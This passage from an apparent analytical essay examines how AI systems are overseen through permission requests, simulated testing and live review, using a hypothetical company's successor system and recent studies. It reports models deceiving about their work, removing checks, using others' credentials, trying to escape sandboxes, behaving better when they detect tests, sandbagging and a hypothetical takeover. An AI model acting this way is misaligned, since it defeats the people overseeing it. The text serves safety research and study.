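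Plaut and colleagues set a stricter target in 2024. In their model, the payoff of each decision is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that decision, and the system tries to maximise the product of these payoffs. Small risks add up because the payoffs are multiplied. If each of the successor's decisions is 99.999% safe, its chance of getting through a day of 100,000 decisions without a catastrophe is only about 37%. The system can ask a mentor, a supervisor who shows what they would do. Regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the system's.

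Their first result assumes no limit on how complicated the mentor's policy can be. In the worst case, any system that asks the mentor about a shrinking share of its decisions is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would never cause one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where the mentor's answer in one gives no information about the others. A system that asks too rarely has to guess in most regions, and its errors accumulate.

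The positive result adds the assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the standard theory, where mistakes are never fatal. Both results also assume that the system can transfer answers between similar situations:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Here m(x) is what the mentor would do in situation x, and μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The inequality means that using the mentor's answer from a similar situation x′ adds little risk, up to a fixed constant L. The algorithm keeps a weighted set of candidate policies and usually follows one of them. It occasionally asks the mentor about a random decision to improve the weights, and it always asks if the mentor hasn't already recommended the action it is about to take in a sufficiently similar situation.

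With this algorithm, both the total regret and the share of decisions referred approach zero as the number of decisions, T, grows, but the share can fall very slowly. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the upper limit on that share shrinks roughly as T to the power −1/(4n + 2). Leaving out constants and logarithms, with n = 1 the limit is about 15% for 100,000 decisions and 5% for 100 million. With n = 10, it is 76% and 65%. An actual system might refer far fewer decisions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the company would get only 1,000 referrals a day.

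*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning a high reward, in a world that never resets and may contain infinitely many states. Earlier theorems, including Kosoy's, assumed a finite number of states, so a system with enough time could ask about every one. That would be impossible in a real server network, which is never in exactly the same state twice. The tradeoff is that the system learns to do nearly as well as its mentor, while Kosoy's can do better.

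The main weakness of these theorems is that they all assume a reliable adviser. Kosoy's adviser never enters a trap. Plaut and colleagues measure the system against its mentor, so if the mentor would eventually wipe the database, the system could wipe it too and still have low regret. They accept this, and suggest that if nobody can provide an almost always safe mentor for a high-stakes application, it may be better not to build it. That condition is hard to meet because real reviewers make mistakes.

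The similarity assumption is also hard to satisfy. A folder with the only copy of the invoices may look exactly like a hundred harmless folders, and if the successor's measure of similarity doesn't capture the difference, the successor won't ask for permission.

In the theorems, the system also gets more than permission when it asks. It gets an action to copy, whereas a refusal alone would leave it to find an alternative. It then learns from the answer, so it can ask less often later.

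### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) adds a layer of permission to a finished system without changing the system itself. At each step, the system proposes an action. A separate policy for the AI then chooses "play" (go ahead) or "ask", while the human simultaneously chooses "trust" or "oversee". If the AI asks and the human oversees, the human can replace the action or shut the system down. Otherwise the action goes ahead, so the human can't stop an AI that chooses to play. Overman and Bayati left out a forced override so they could study when an AI would defer voluntarily.

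In their main theorem, Overman and Bayati prove that if the AI benefits from switching from asking to playing in some situation, the human can't be worse off, provided two conditions hold. The game must be a Markov potential game, in which one shared function records how much either player gains by changing its own policy. The part of the human's value outside that function also must not fall when the AI asks less. Both conditions hold if the two players have the same reward. The theorem is then true almost by definition, because whatever benefits one benefits the other, and the difficult task is giving the AI that reward. Overman and Bayati also prove a weaker version for rewards that differ slightly. If each player's private reward adds at most κ per step, the human loses at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on future rewards. With γ = 0.99, that limit is 400κ, so small differences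 can add up.

The proposed shared reward has a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. If any pair of policies avoids all unsafe actions, one such pair does so with the least oversight, and neither player can reduce the small penalties by changing only its own policy without allowing unsafe actions.

Overman and Bayati tested the idea on 144 scenarios built from ToolEmu, a collection of simulated tasks in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email and payment services. In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to give guests access to a smart lock but doesn't make clear who should have access or for how long. Overman and Bayati turned each scenario into a small map of safe and risky states. They trained two language models with about 30 billion parameters on 114 of the scenarios and kept the other 30 for testing. One model played the AI and the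 other the human.

Over ten training runs, the AI asked at 99.4% of risky states on average and at 3.9% of safe ones. The model playing the human chose to oversee at 99.8% of risky states and 2.7% of safe ones. The average test reward rose from about −20 to +8.4. The AI's ask rate at safe states ranged from 0% to 19.3% between runs, while at risky states it never fell below 97.9%.

Suppose the company's successor asked for permission at these average rates, and 1,000 of its 100,000 daily decisions were risky. It would refer 994 of the risky decisions and miss six. It would also refer about 3,860 of the 99,000 safe ones, so roughly four in five referrals would be unnecessary. At the rate from the worst run for safe states, it would make more than 19,000 unnecessary referrals a day.

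The experiment shows that one model can learn when to ask and another, playing the human, can learn when to oversee. It provides little evidence about whether oversight helps, because in the simulation a risky step always turned out safely if the AI asked and the "human" oversaw it. Overman and Bayati describe tests with real people as important future work.

### When later correction is enough

In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano describes low-stakes situations, in which a system needs no permission. People in these situations care very little about any small number of decisions. They care about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. Distribution shift is then a temporary problem. The successor may handle an unfamiliar kind of fault badly for a while, but the supervisor scores those decisions, the engineers retrain the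 successor, and its behaviour improves before the damage becomes serious.

The formal version uses two quantities. The largest difference that one decision can make to the expected outcome is ρ, and k is the delay, counted in decisions, before the system has learned from new data. Over T decisions, the aim is to do no worse than a well-aligned system by more than a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T.

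The product ρk is roughly the damage that the system can do before retraining corrects it. If the engineers retrain the successor every night, k is 100,000. If its worst possible restart wastes ten cents' worth of work, ρk is $10,000, which the company can probably afford. If one decision can destroy a database worth $1 million, ρk is $100 billion, and the limit is too high to be useful. Retraining afterward won't restore the database, so someone has to stop that decision beforehand.

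The condition depends on continued training, so a successor whose weights never change doesn't benefit from it, even if all its decisions are small. The supervisor must also be able to recognise a bad decision afterwards. Christiano's mathematical argument relies on a property that neural networks lack, although he expects something similar to hold for them in practice.

Christiano points out that low-stakes decisions can still be dangerous, because a situation can deteriorate in thousands of small steps that people don't understand. The company's successor might give one more employee access to one more folder every day. A reviewer could reverse any of these changes in seconds but might see no reason to, and after two years half the staff could have access to the payroll.

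*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) applies a similar distinction to AI agents. At the third level of its scale of autonomy, an agent may act without a person's approval only if someone can reverse the action or has prepared a way to limit the harm. Saving a change to a code repository qualifies because the previous version is kept, but sending commands to an industrial chemical process doesn't. Reversibility often has a time limit. A deleted file, for example, may be recoverable only until the system overwrites it, so a supervisor who reads the log once a week may be too late to restore it.

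### Relaxing permission as the record grows

A careful permission system will hold many decisions that turn out to be harmless. Several recent proposals therefore begin with tight control and loosen it as the AI builds a good record. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) has four levels. An agent first drafts actions without carrying them out, then acts with a person's approval each time, then acts freely while a person checks a sample, and finally acts freely subject to later audit. An agent has a separate level for each skill, so the company's successor could restart servers freely while only drafting changes to staff access.

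Most of these schemes make trust harder to gain than to lose. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent gains autonomy at a skill only with evidence of competence and a person's recorded authorisation, but loses it automatically when quality falls. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) likewise requires a person to approve and document every increase in autonomy. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) studies a policy with different thresholds for reducing and restoring an agent's authority, so two agents now in the same condition may have different powers because of their histories.

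*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes how a software team might apply the idea. The team's agents install routine updates to third-party code without asking, because the team trusts its automatic tests to catch faults. Any change to the login system needs an approved plan and a review of each step. After three months, the updates have caused no incidents, but two changes to the login system have raised serious questions. The team then reviews how much freedom the agents should have in each kind of work and records its decision, so that this doesn't depend on individual habits.

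People already relax permission requirements informally. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, an Anthropic study of millions of interactions found that experienced users of its coding agent approve fewer steps but interrupt more often when something looks unusual. The heaviest users let it work for more than 40 minutes at a time. Experienced users have moved from permission towards monitoring, which works only if they notice a problem before it does harm.

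A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. A statistical rule of thumb is that if n trials produce no failures, we can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 3/n. Suppose the supervisor approves 1,000 deletions a day for 90 days and none turns out badly. The true failure rate could still be 1 in 30,000, or about one bad deletion a month. The calculation also assumes that future deletions will resemble past ones and that the successor will behave the same way when nobody has to approve them.

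The record also covers only one version of the system. In *Soei* (2026), an agent must meet a standard of evidence for each level of autonomy, and it loses that level if later tests or real work show a decline, for example after a model upgrade. On that view, a successor shouldn't automatically inherit its predecessor's autonomy.

One failure a month may be tolerable for server restarts, but not for deletions that could destroy the only copy of some data. *The Agentic Company OS* therefore requires a person's approval for legal commitments, large refunds and hiring decisions, however good the agent's record is elsewhere. It also prevents agents from editing their own trust levels.

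## Whether simulated lives predict behaviour in deployment

Under training supervision, a clean record in simulation is the last evidence the supervisor gets before leaving. The company's successor could behave well in 20,000 simulated lives and still behave badly on the real network. Its failures may be too rare to appear in the simulation, or it may meet situations that the engineers didn't simulate. It may also recognise the simulation and behave differently there.

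### Failures too rare to appear

Suppose the successor fails in each life with probability p, and the lives are independent, meaning that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. The probability that n lives all go well is then

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The usual 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

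p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which also gives the limit for the supervisor's 90 days of approved deletions. For 20,000 simulated lives without a failure, the limit is 3/20,000, or 1.5 failures per 10,000 lives. A successor that failed at that rate would fail about 150 times in a million real runs.

A simulated life in the example contains 1,000 decisions, so a deployed successor making 100,000 decisions a day goes through the equivalent of 100 lives daily. If its failure rate were at the limit, it would fail about once every 67 days, which is tolerable only if the failures are easy to correct. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the record can't show this. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million clean lives.

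The lives are also unlikely to be independent. Engineers might write 200 scenes and run each one 100 times with small changes. If the result depends almost entirely on the scene, the supervisor learns about as much from the 20,000 lives as from 200 independent ones, and the limit rises to 3/200, or 1.5%. Failures in deployment can also cluster. If a software update triggers bad behaviour, the successor may repeat it on every server that installs the update.

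The calculation also holds only if every life tested the same successor. Training changes the weights between batches, so a clean life from the first week tested an earlier version. The engineers would need to freeze the weights and then run 20,000 new lives in scenes the successor hasn't practised. The supervisor must also notice every failure. If it catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 3 in 10,000.

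Simulated lives could fail to reveal a rare disaster even if they matched reality perfectly and the successor couldn't tell which runs were real. Suppose the successor has a 1 in 200,000 chance of wiping the database in each run. It then has about a 90% chance of never doing so in 20,000 simulated lives. Over 200,000 real runs, which would take the company about five and a half years, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once.

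Engineers can respond by deliberately searching for failures. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, describes AI "auditor agents" that change a model's task and surroundings, watch what it does, and use the result to plan their next attempt. The agents found models using other people's credentials to complete tasks and removing checks that blocked progress. Some models tried to leave their isolated environment to recover lost data, or invented replacement records without telling the user. A search like this can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen in ordinary work.

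Another approach applies the same statistics to a different sample. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues point out in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that a catastrophe occurring once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest that future versions could sample risky situations more often and then correct for the bias. Suppose the successor faces the deletion of a last remaining copy in one real run out of 1,000. A random sample of 20,000 lives would contain only about 20 such deletions, so the engineers include one in every life. If the successor never fails, the upper bound on its failure rate in such situations is 1.5 in 10,000, so those situations contribute at most 1.5 failures per 10 million runs overall. But the engineers must already know which situations are dangerous and how often they occur.

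### Situations the simulation left out

The rule of three applies only to runs like the simulated ones, and deployment will bring some that differ. This distribution shift can give the successor new opportunities as well as new problems. For example, the company may buy another firm and connect that firm's old servers to the network, or an administrator may give the successor wider access because it has been reliable so far.

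New opportunities in deployment can reveal that the successor learned the wrong goal. Suppose the engineers want it to keep the company's systems working, but it has learned to keep a status dashboard green. In every simulated life, the dashboard was accurate and the successor couldn't edit it, so it could only turn the dashboard green by repairing the fault. Both goals led to the same actions and scores, so the training algorithm couldn't distinguish them. When the company puts the successor in charge of the dashboard a year later, it starts switching off alarms to keep the dashboard green.

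Another million simulated lives of the same kind wouldn't reveal this. The engineers would have to simulate one in which the successor could edit the dashboard, which they would think to do only if they already suspected the difference.

But a bad act in deployment doesn't prove that the system learned the wrong goal. In a case OpenAI describes, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. It may have misunderstood, and the act alone doesn't show whether it would have done the same under a clearer instruction.

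Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, describes a much more dangerous departure. Her hypothetical model, Alex, learns many difficult tasks from human feedback. People make systematic mistakes in judging its work, so deceit sometimes earns a higher score than honesty. Alex understands how its training works and learns to exploit it. While people can easily correct Alex, it earns the most reward mostly by being useful and looking safe. Once many copies are deployed and people no longer follow what they do, Alex may earn more by taking control of the rewards. Cotra argues that a model with some other long-term aim would also have reason to seize control. If people stopped an attempt and penalised it, Alex might learn to wait for a better chance.

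Her conclusion assumes that the developer races to build the most powerful model it can, that this style of training works well enough to produce one, and that the developer takes only basic precautions against a takeover. Cotra also calls the scenario very simplified. It still shows a problem for training supervision, because Alex's good behaviour in the laboratory would look the same as that of a model that wanted to help.

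Experiments disagree about how far a bad habit spreads beyond the training that produced it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts a 2025 experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code. The model then behaved badly in general, and suggested theft and violence to people who asked how to make money. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a model was taught about reward hacks and trained in environments Anthropic had really used, learning to cheat there could lead to other kinds of severe misbehaviour.

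Qi and colleagues at Anthropic found a narrower effect in an August 2026 experiment, according to Astral Codex Ten. They trained a version of Claude, which they called "Hacker Opus", on the worst environments they could find. It cheated on graded tasks but still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. They could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible.

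If the company's successor had learned to guess passwords in its simulated lives, the two 2025 results would suggest a risk of wider dishonesty. Hacker Opus suggests that it would misbehave mainly where the work resembled a graded task. The company would still have reason to worry, because a repair ticket that closes after an automatic check closely resembles a graded task.

### Building simulated lives from real records

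Engineers have less to imagine if they start from records of real work. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took conversations from an earlier ChatGPT model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. A newer model wrote the next reply, and an automatic grader checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used the results to forecast how often each kind would occur after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments.

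The forecasts were useful but uneven. OpenAI's researchers compared the simulation with a set of prompts that had caused trouble before. In 13 cases where the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 12 times and the troublesome prompts did so seven times. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates. In 11 of 20 categories, the simulation was more accurate than a guess that nothing would change from the previous model, but it was no better overall. Among the 11 categories where behaviour had really changed, it was more accurate in eight.

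Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software. Changes in what people asked mattered much less. With an exact copy of the software, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This may give the company some hope, because its servers are easier to copy than the rest of its network.

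Agents are harder to simulate than chats because an agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result can depend on files and services outside the conversation. Rebuilding these exactly may be impossible, and letting an unreleased model use the live services could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model invent the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. They gave it the original session, a matching copy of the code, a database of past tool responses, and permission to read from network services without changing them. A separate model, asked to tell a real continuation from a simulated one, mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have those aids, this happened 11.6% of the time.

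The company could do something similar with its old system's logs. It could rebuild last March's outage up to a difficult decision and let the successor continue from there. If the company had no logs, it could use another firm's, with some loss of accuracy. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold.

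But old records cover only what people asked of the old system and what it had the power to do. If the predecessor could never edit the dashboard, its logs can't show what the successor will do with that access. Williams and colleagues similarly warn that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do.

Records of failures are especially useful. OpenAI built tests from its long-running model's failures and found that improvement on them led to safer behaviour in real work. But it could build those tests only after staff had seen the model fail.

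### When the successor recognises the test

A realistic simulation is also meant to stop the successor from treating tests differently from work. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to notice that it is being tested. Researchers have found that some models comply with their developers' wishes only when they believe someone is observing them.

Models were already good at spotting tests in 2025. Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, where human reviewers scored 0.996. The models also tended to mistake real use for tests.

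Williams and colleagues measured whether GPT-5.2 recognised tests in three ways. They asked a fresh copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test. One monitor searched the original model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested, and another searched for any reasoning about grading or oversight. The table compares real conversations, the simulation built from records, and two groups of conventional safety tests.

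| Setting | Fresh copy called it a test | Reasoning mentioned being tested | Reasoning considered grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulation from real records | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |

A model may be able to recognise far more tests than it mentions in writing. The fresh copy identified every reward-hacking test, while the original model mentioned a test in only 1.2% of them. The comparison isn't exact, because a model may answer a question correctly without having thought about it beforehand.

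The difference between tests and real work matters more than either figure alone. Suppose a successor breaks rules only in runs it thinks are real, and judges which runs are real as the fresh copy of GPT-5.2 did. It would behave well in almost every conventional test but be ready to break rules in about 95% of real runs. It would also think about 95% of runs in the simulation built from records were real, so the supervisor would have a good chance of catching it there.

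This advantage may not last. OpenAI warns that newer models are better at noticing inconsistent tool responses and obstacles that look staged, so a setting that seemed real to one generation may look artificial to the next. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card (safety report) that OpenAI published with those models in November 2026, which reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

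Training can encourage models to reason about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the task as presented, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) call "metagaming" in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. Metagaming became more common during some of the reinforcement learning that raised the abilities of OpenAI's o3 and later models. The increase appeared in safety tests, ability tests and games, so disguising only the safety tests better wouldn't remove it.

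### What recognition changes

Researchers can check whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by suppressing that recognition. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card that describes such an experiment. Researchers identified patterns in a model's internal activity that were linked to recognising tests, and inhibited them while an automated audit looked for misbehaviour. Inhibiting one pattern, which distinguished testing from conversation, made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. Its rate of misbehaviour rose above the normal rates for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but stayed below that of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

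Interfering with a model's internal activity could make it behave worse for reasons unrelated to recognising a test. To check for this, the researchers also inhibited random patterns, and this had much smaller effects. So some of the model's good behaviour in the audit probably depended on recognising that it was a test, although inhibiting most of the patterns linked to recognition also had little effect.

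On November 3, 2026, OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published a comparison of six models' behaviour in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations from real coding work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

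The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain the gap. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted trick will think it should ignore the warning. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only roughly match test cases to real ones, and that six models are a small sample.

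Together, the two results mean that the engineers can't allow for recognition just by demanding a higher score. Recognition can make the successor look safer or less safe, depending on what it thinks the engineers want. Comparisons between models are more reliable. OpenAI says that models with better scores in the warnings test also tended to do better in real use.

A model that recognises a test could also hide what it can do. Anthropic says in its 2026 risk report that a model might "sandbag", or deliberately do badly in a test of dangerous abilities, perhaps to improve its chances of release or to reduce later monitoring. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic now builds some tests from real internal transcripts. The company accepts that its measures of this recognition are imperfect and that models may notice tests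 more often than researchers believe.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers track how often models recognise tests and set limits that would block them from going further, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A limit on how often a model says it recognises a test would be easy to measure, but the model could meet it by not saying so, especially if training penalised it for speaking.

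### Whether researchers can study these failures in advance

Christiano argued in 2022 that researchers can study many such failures in the laboratory before they become catastrophic. He thought they could almost certainly do this for reward hacking, and clearly measure whether a remedy was working. He was less sure about models that behave well in training only so that they can pursue their own aims later. If such models turn out to be a problem, he thought there was a more than 50% chance that researchers could study them in the same way.

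He reasoned that a safety method usually depends on something researchers can check in a weaker model. For example, the company's engineers might rely on the successor being unable to tell a staged emergency from a real one, which they can test by showing it both and asking which is which. They could also look for a sudden change as models improve. A weak model might try to cheat and get caught, while a stronger one behaves well until it can disable its supervisor. If that pattern appeared in a contained experiment, it would be a reason to be wary of good behaviour in general.

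Critics reply that methods developed in a laboratory may stop working when a system gains real resources. For instance, a model that can keep notes on the internet may no longer hold everything it knows in its weights, where researchers would look for it. Christiano thought his plan could fall short if developers understood a failure but didn't know how to fix it, if a remedy worked only on models no more capable than people, or if the dangerous behaviour appeared without any earlier version to study.

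Later research supports him on measurement. Qi and colleagues deliberately built a model that cheats and identified what triggered the cheating, and Williams and colleagues measured recognition. There is less evidence that the remedies will last. OpenAI expects to keep rebuilding its tests as models improve, and says that the evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

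### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done. Jain said it also continued with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

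These faults would weaken either form of oversight. At the hypothetical company, a successor with these faults might delete the invoices without asking permission and then leave the deletion out of its report.

Jain described a tradeoff between staying within a task's limits and giving up too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone than earlier models to what OpenAI calls laziness, and better at finishing difficult tasks without help. OpenAI still held it back, a decision its chief executive, Sam Altman, called part of the normal course of business. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company hoped to train the same base model with more reinforcement learning and use it for later releases.

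The decision shows that tests can find faults early enough for a willing developer to act on them, at least when the faults are common enough to appear in testing. It also relied on a comparison with the previous model. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that tests are better suited to such comparisons than to predicting an exact rate of failure.

The tests' predictions of how GPT-6.1 Astra would have behaved in public use are much harder to check. Deployment can expose the mistake when tests wrongly clear a model, as it did with OpenAI's long-running model, but a model that is wrongly held back never does the work that would reveal the error.

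## Whether a live supervisor catches bad decisions

A live supervisor can stop a bad decision that every test missed, but only if the decision reaches the supervisor and the supervisor then refuses it. Let r be the chance that a bad decision becomes a referral, and d the chance that the supervisor refuses a bad referral. The catch rate is

c = r × d.

Suppose 10 of the successor's 100,000 daily decisions are bad. The company's rule refers 1,000 decisions to the supervisor, including 8 of the bad ones, and the supervisor refuses 90% of those 8. The catch rate is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so on an average day the supervisor stops 7.2 bad decisions and 2.8 go through. Of those 2.8, the rule didn't refer 2, and the supervisor approved the other 0.8.

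The catch rate can't exceed the lower of the two factors, so even a perfect supervisor would miss two bad decisions a day under this rule. A broader rule would refer more of them but make the supervisor busier. If the company referred 5,000 decisions a day, the referrals might include 9.5 of the bad ones, but a busier supervisor who refused only 60% of those would stop 5.7. The theorems about asking for help mostly avoid this problem by assuming a reliable adviser.

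The referral rate is hard to measure because nobody looks at the decisions that the rule lets through. Checking a random sample of them would help. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI screens much of its models' activity with lightweight detectors, then further reviews a random 5% of the activity that passes. If the company did the same, it would have to read 4,950 more decisions a day. The sample would include a missed bad decision about once every ten days, so the company would need months to learn much about r.

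### Eight bad requests in a thousand

The supervisor sees one bad request for every 124 harmless ones. At two requests a minute, that is about one bad request an hour. A supervisor who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.2% of the time, and might not hear about the mistakes until months later.

Careful supervisors get discouraging feedback too. A supervisor who refuses 90% of the bad requests but also 2% of the harmless ones will make about 7 correct refusals and 20 mistaken ones that day. Nearly three in four refusals are false alarms that delay somebody's work, so the supervisor learns that a suspicious request is usually fine.

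Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects it with approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after repeated requests. Routine decisions encourage quick, habitual judgement, and people don't easily switch to slow analysis in the middle of a task. Experts also rely too much on AI, especially slightly outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language.

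Mitchell and colleagues cite what Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when intervention matters most. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, draw on a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that people may accept an AI's recommendation when checking it takes more effort than relying on it. At the company, opening a backup and reading its contents takes minutes, while approving its deletion takes a second.

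### How often people approve

Most recent measurements come from coding agents, because many of them ask permission before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that supervisors are careless. If only 8 requests in 1,000 are bad, a perfect supervisor approves 99.2% of all requests. To find out whether supervisors notice danger, researchers have to show them requests that the researchers already know are dangerous.

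Anthropic paid for such an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. They worked with the agent in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The company's supervisor, with 1,000 requests in an eight-hour day, would pass that point in under half an hour.

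At a refusal rate of 13.6%, the supervisor would stop about 1.1 of the 10 bad decisions each day, and at 5% only 0.4, so the 90% in the example looks high. However, the testers weren't protecting their own code, and an administrator who would have to repair the payroll database might read more carefully. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was promoting an automatic replacement for these requests. But the fall in refusals during a session is harder to explain by the testers' lack of personal stake, because their stake was the same at the start.

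Fatigue can also lower the referral rate, because people change their settings to avoid the requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission request. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

In Anthropic's study of how experienced users supervise the agent, new users let it proceed without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. According to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki, that share rose above 40% for people with at least 750 sessions, and interruptions rose from 5% to about 9%. The figures don't show whether people interrupt the right actions.

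Adding a second reviewer might help. Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou examined 25,264 sets of code changes that agents proposed on GitHub, a site for sharing code, between May and July 2025. A single developer reviewed, corrected and merged the agent's work in 78.9% of cases, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026). Projects accepted 81.2% of the changes that one person handled and 80.3% of those that several people handled. These similar rates don't show whether a second reviewer catches more, because single reviewers mostly dealt with new features, groups more often dealt with repairs, and the study didn't track later faults.

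### AI reviewers in place of human clicks

In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate AI model, which doesn't tire after 50 requests, judges actions that would otherwise wait for the user's approval. Anthropic lets some actions skip this review, including reading files and editing files inside the current project. Everything else goes through a quick first check that errs towards blocking. If that check blocks an action, the model reviews it again with more careful reasoning.

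On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents, the first check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second check reduced this to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of missed violations from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Because that sample is small, a standard 95% interval around the 17% is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%.

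If the company sent all 100,000 decisions to a reviewer with these final error rates, the reviewer would stop 8.3 of the 10 bad ones, compared with 7.2 for the human supervisor, and would block about 400 harmless ones. A false alarm does less harm here than in a queue for human approval, because the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

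In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised what a command would do, such as overwrite a project's history, but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, "Clean up the PR" is an instruction to tidy a proposed change, and doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. Anthropic hasn't found a change to the reviewer's instructions that fixes this without making the reviewer worse overall.

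Ambiguous instructions can make the error rate much worse. Researchers at HKUST and ETH Zurich gave auto mode 128 ambiguous scenarios about cleaning up branches or files, cancelling jobs and restarting services. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the system let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped, or 81%, and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. Many of the risky actions were file edits that skipped the reviewer. A better reviewer wouldn't have caught those edits, so the failure was partly in r.

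| Test of auto mode | Bad actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: real staff use | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic: invented data leaks | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not tested |
| Anthropic: commands shown to testers | 11% of 1,053 | Not given |
| Machine Heart: ambiguous tasks | 81% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |

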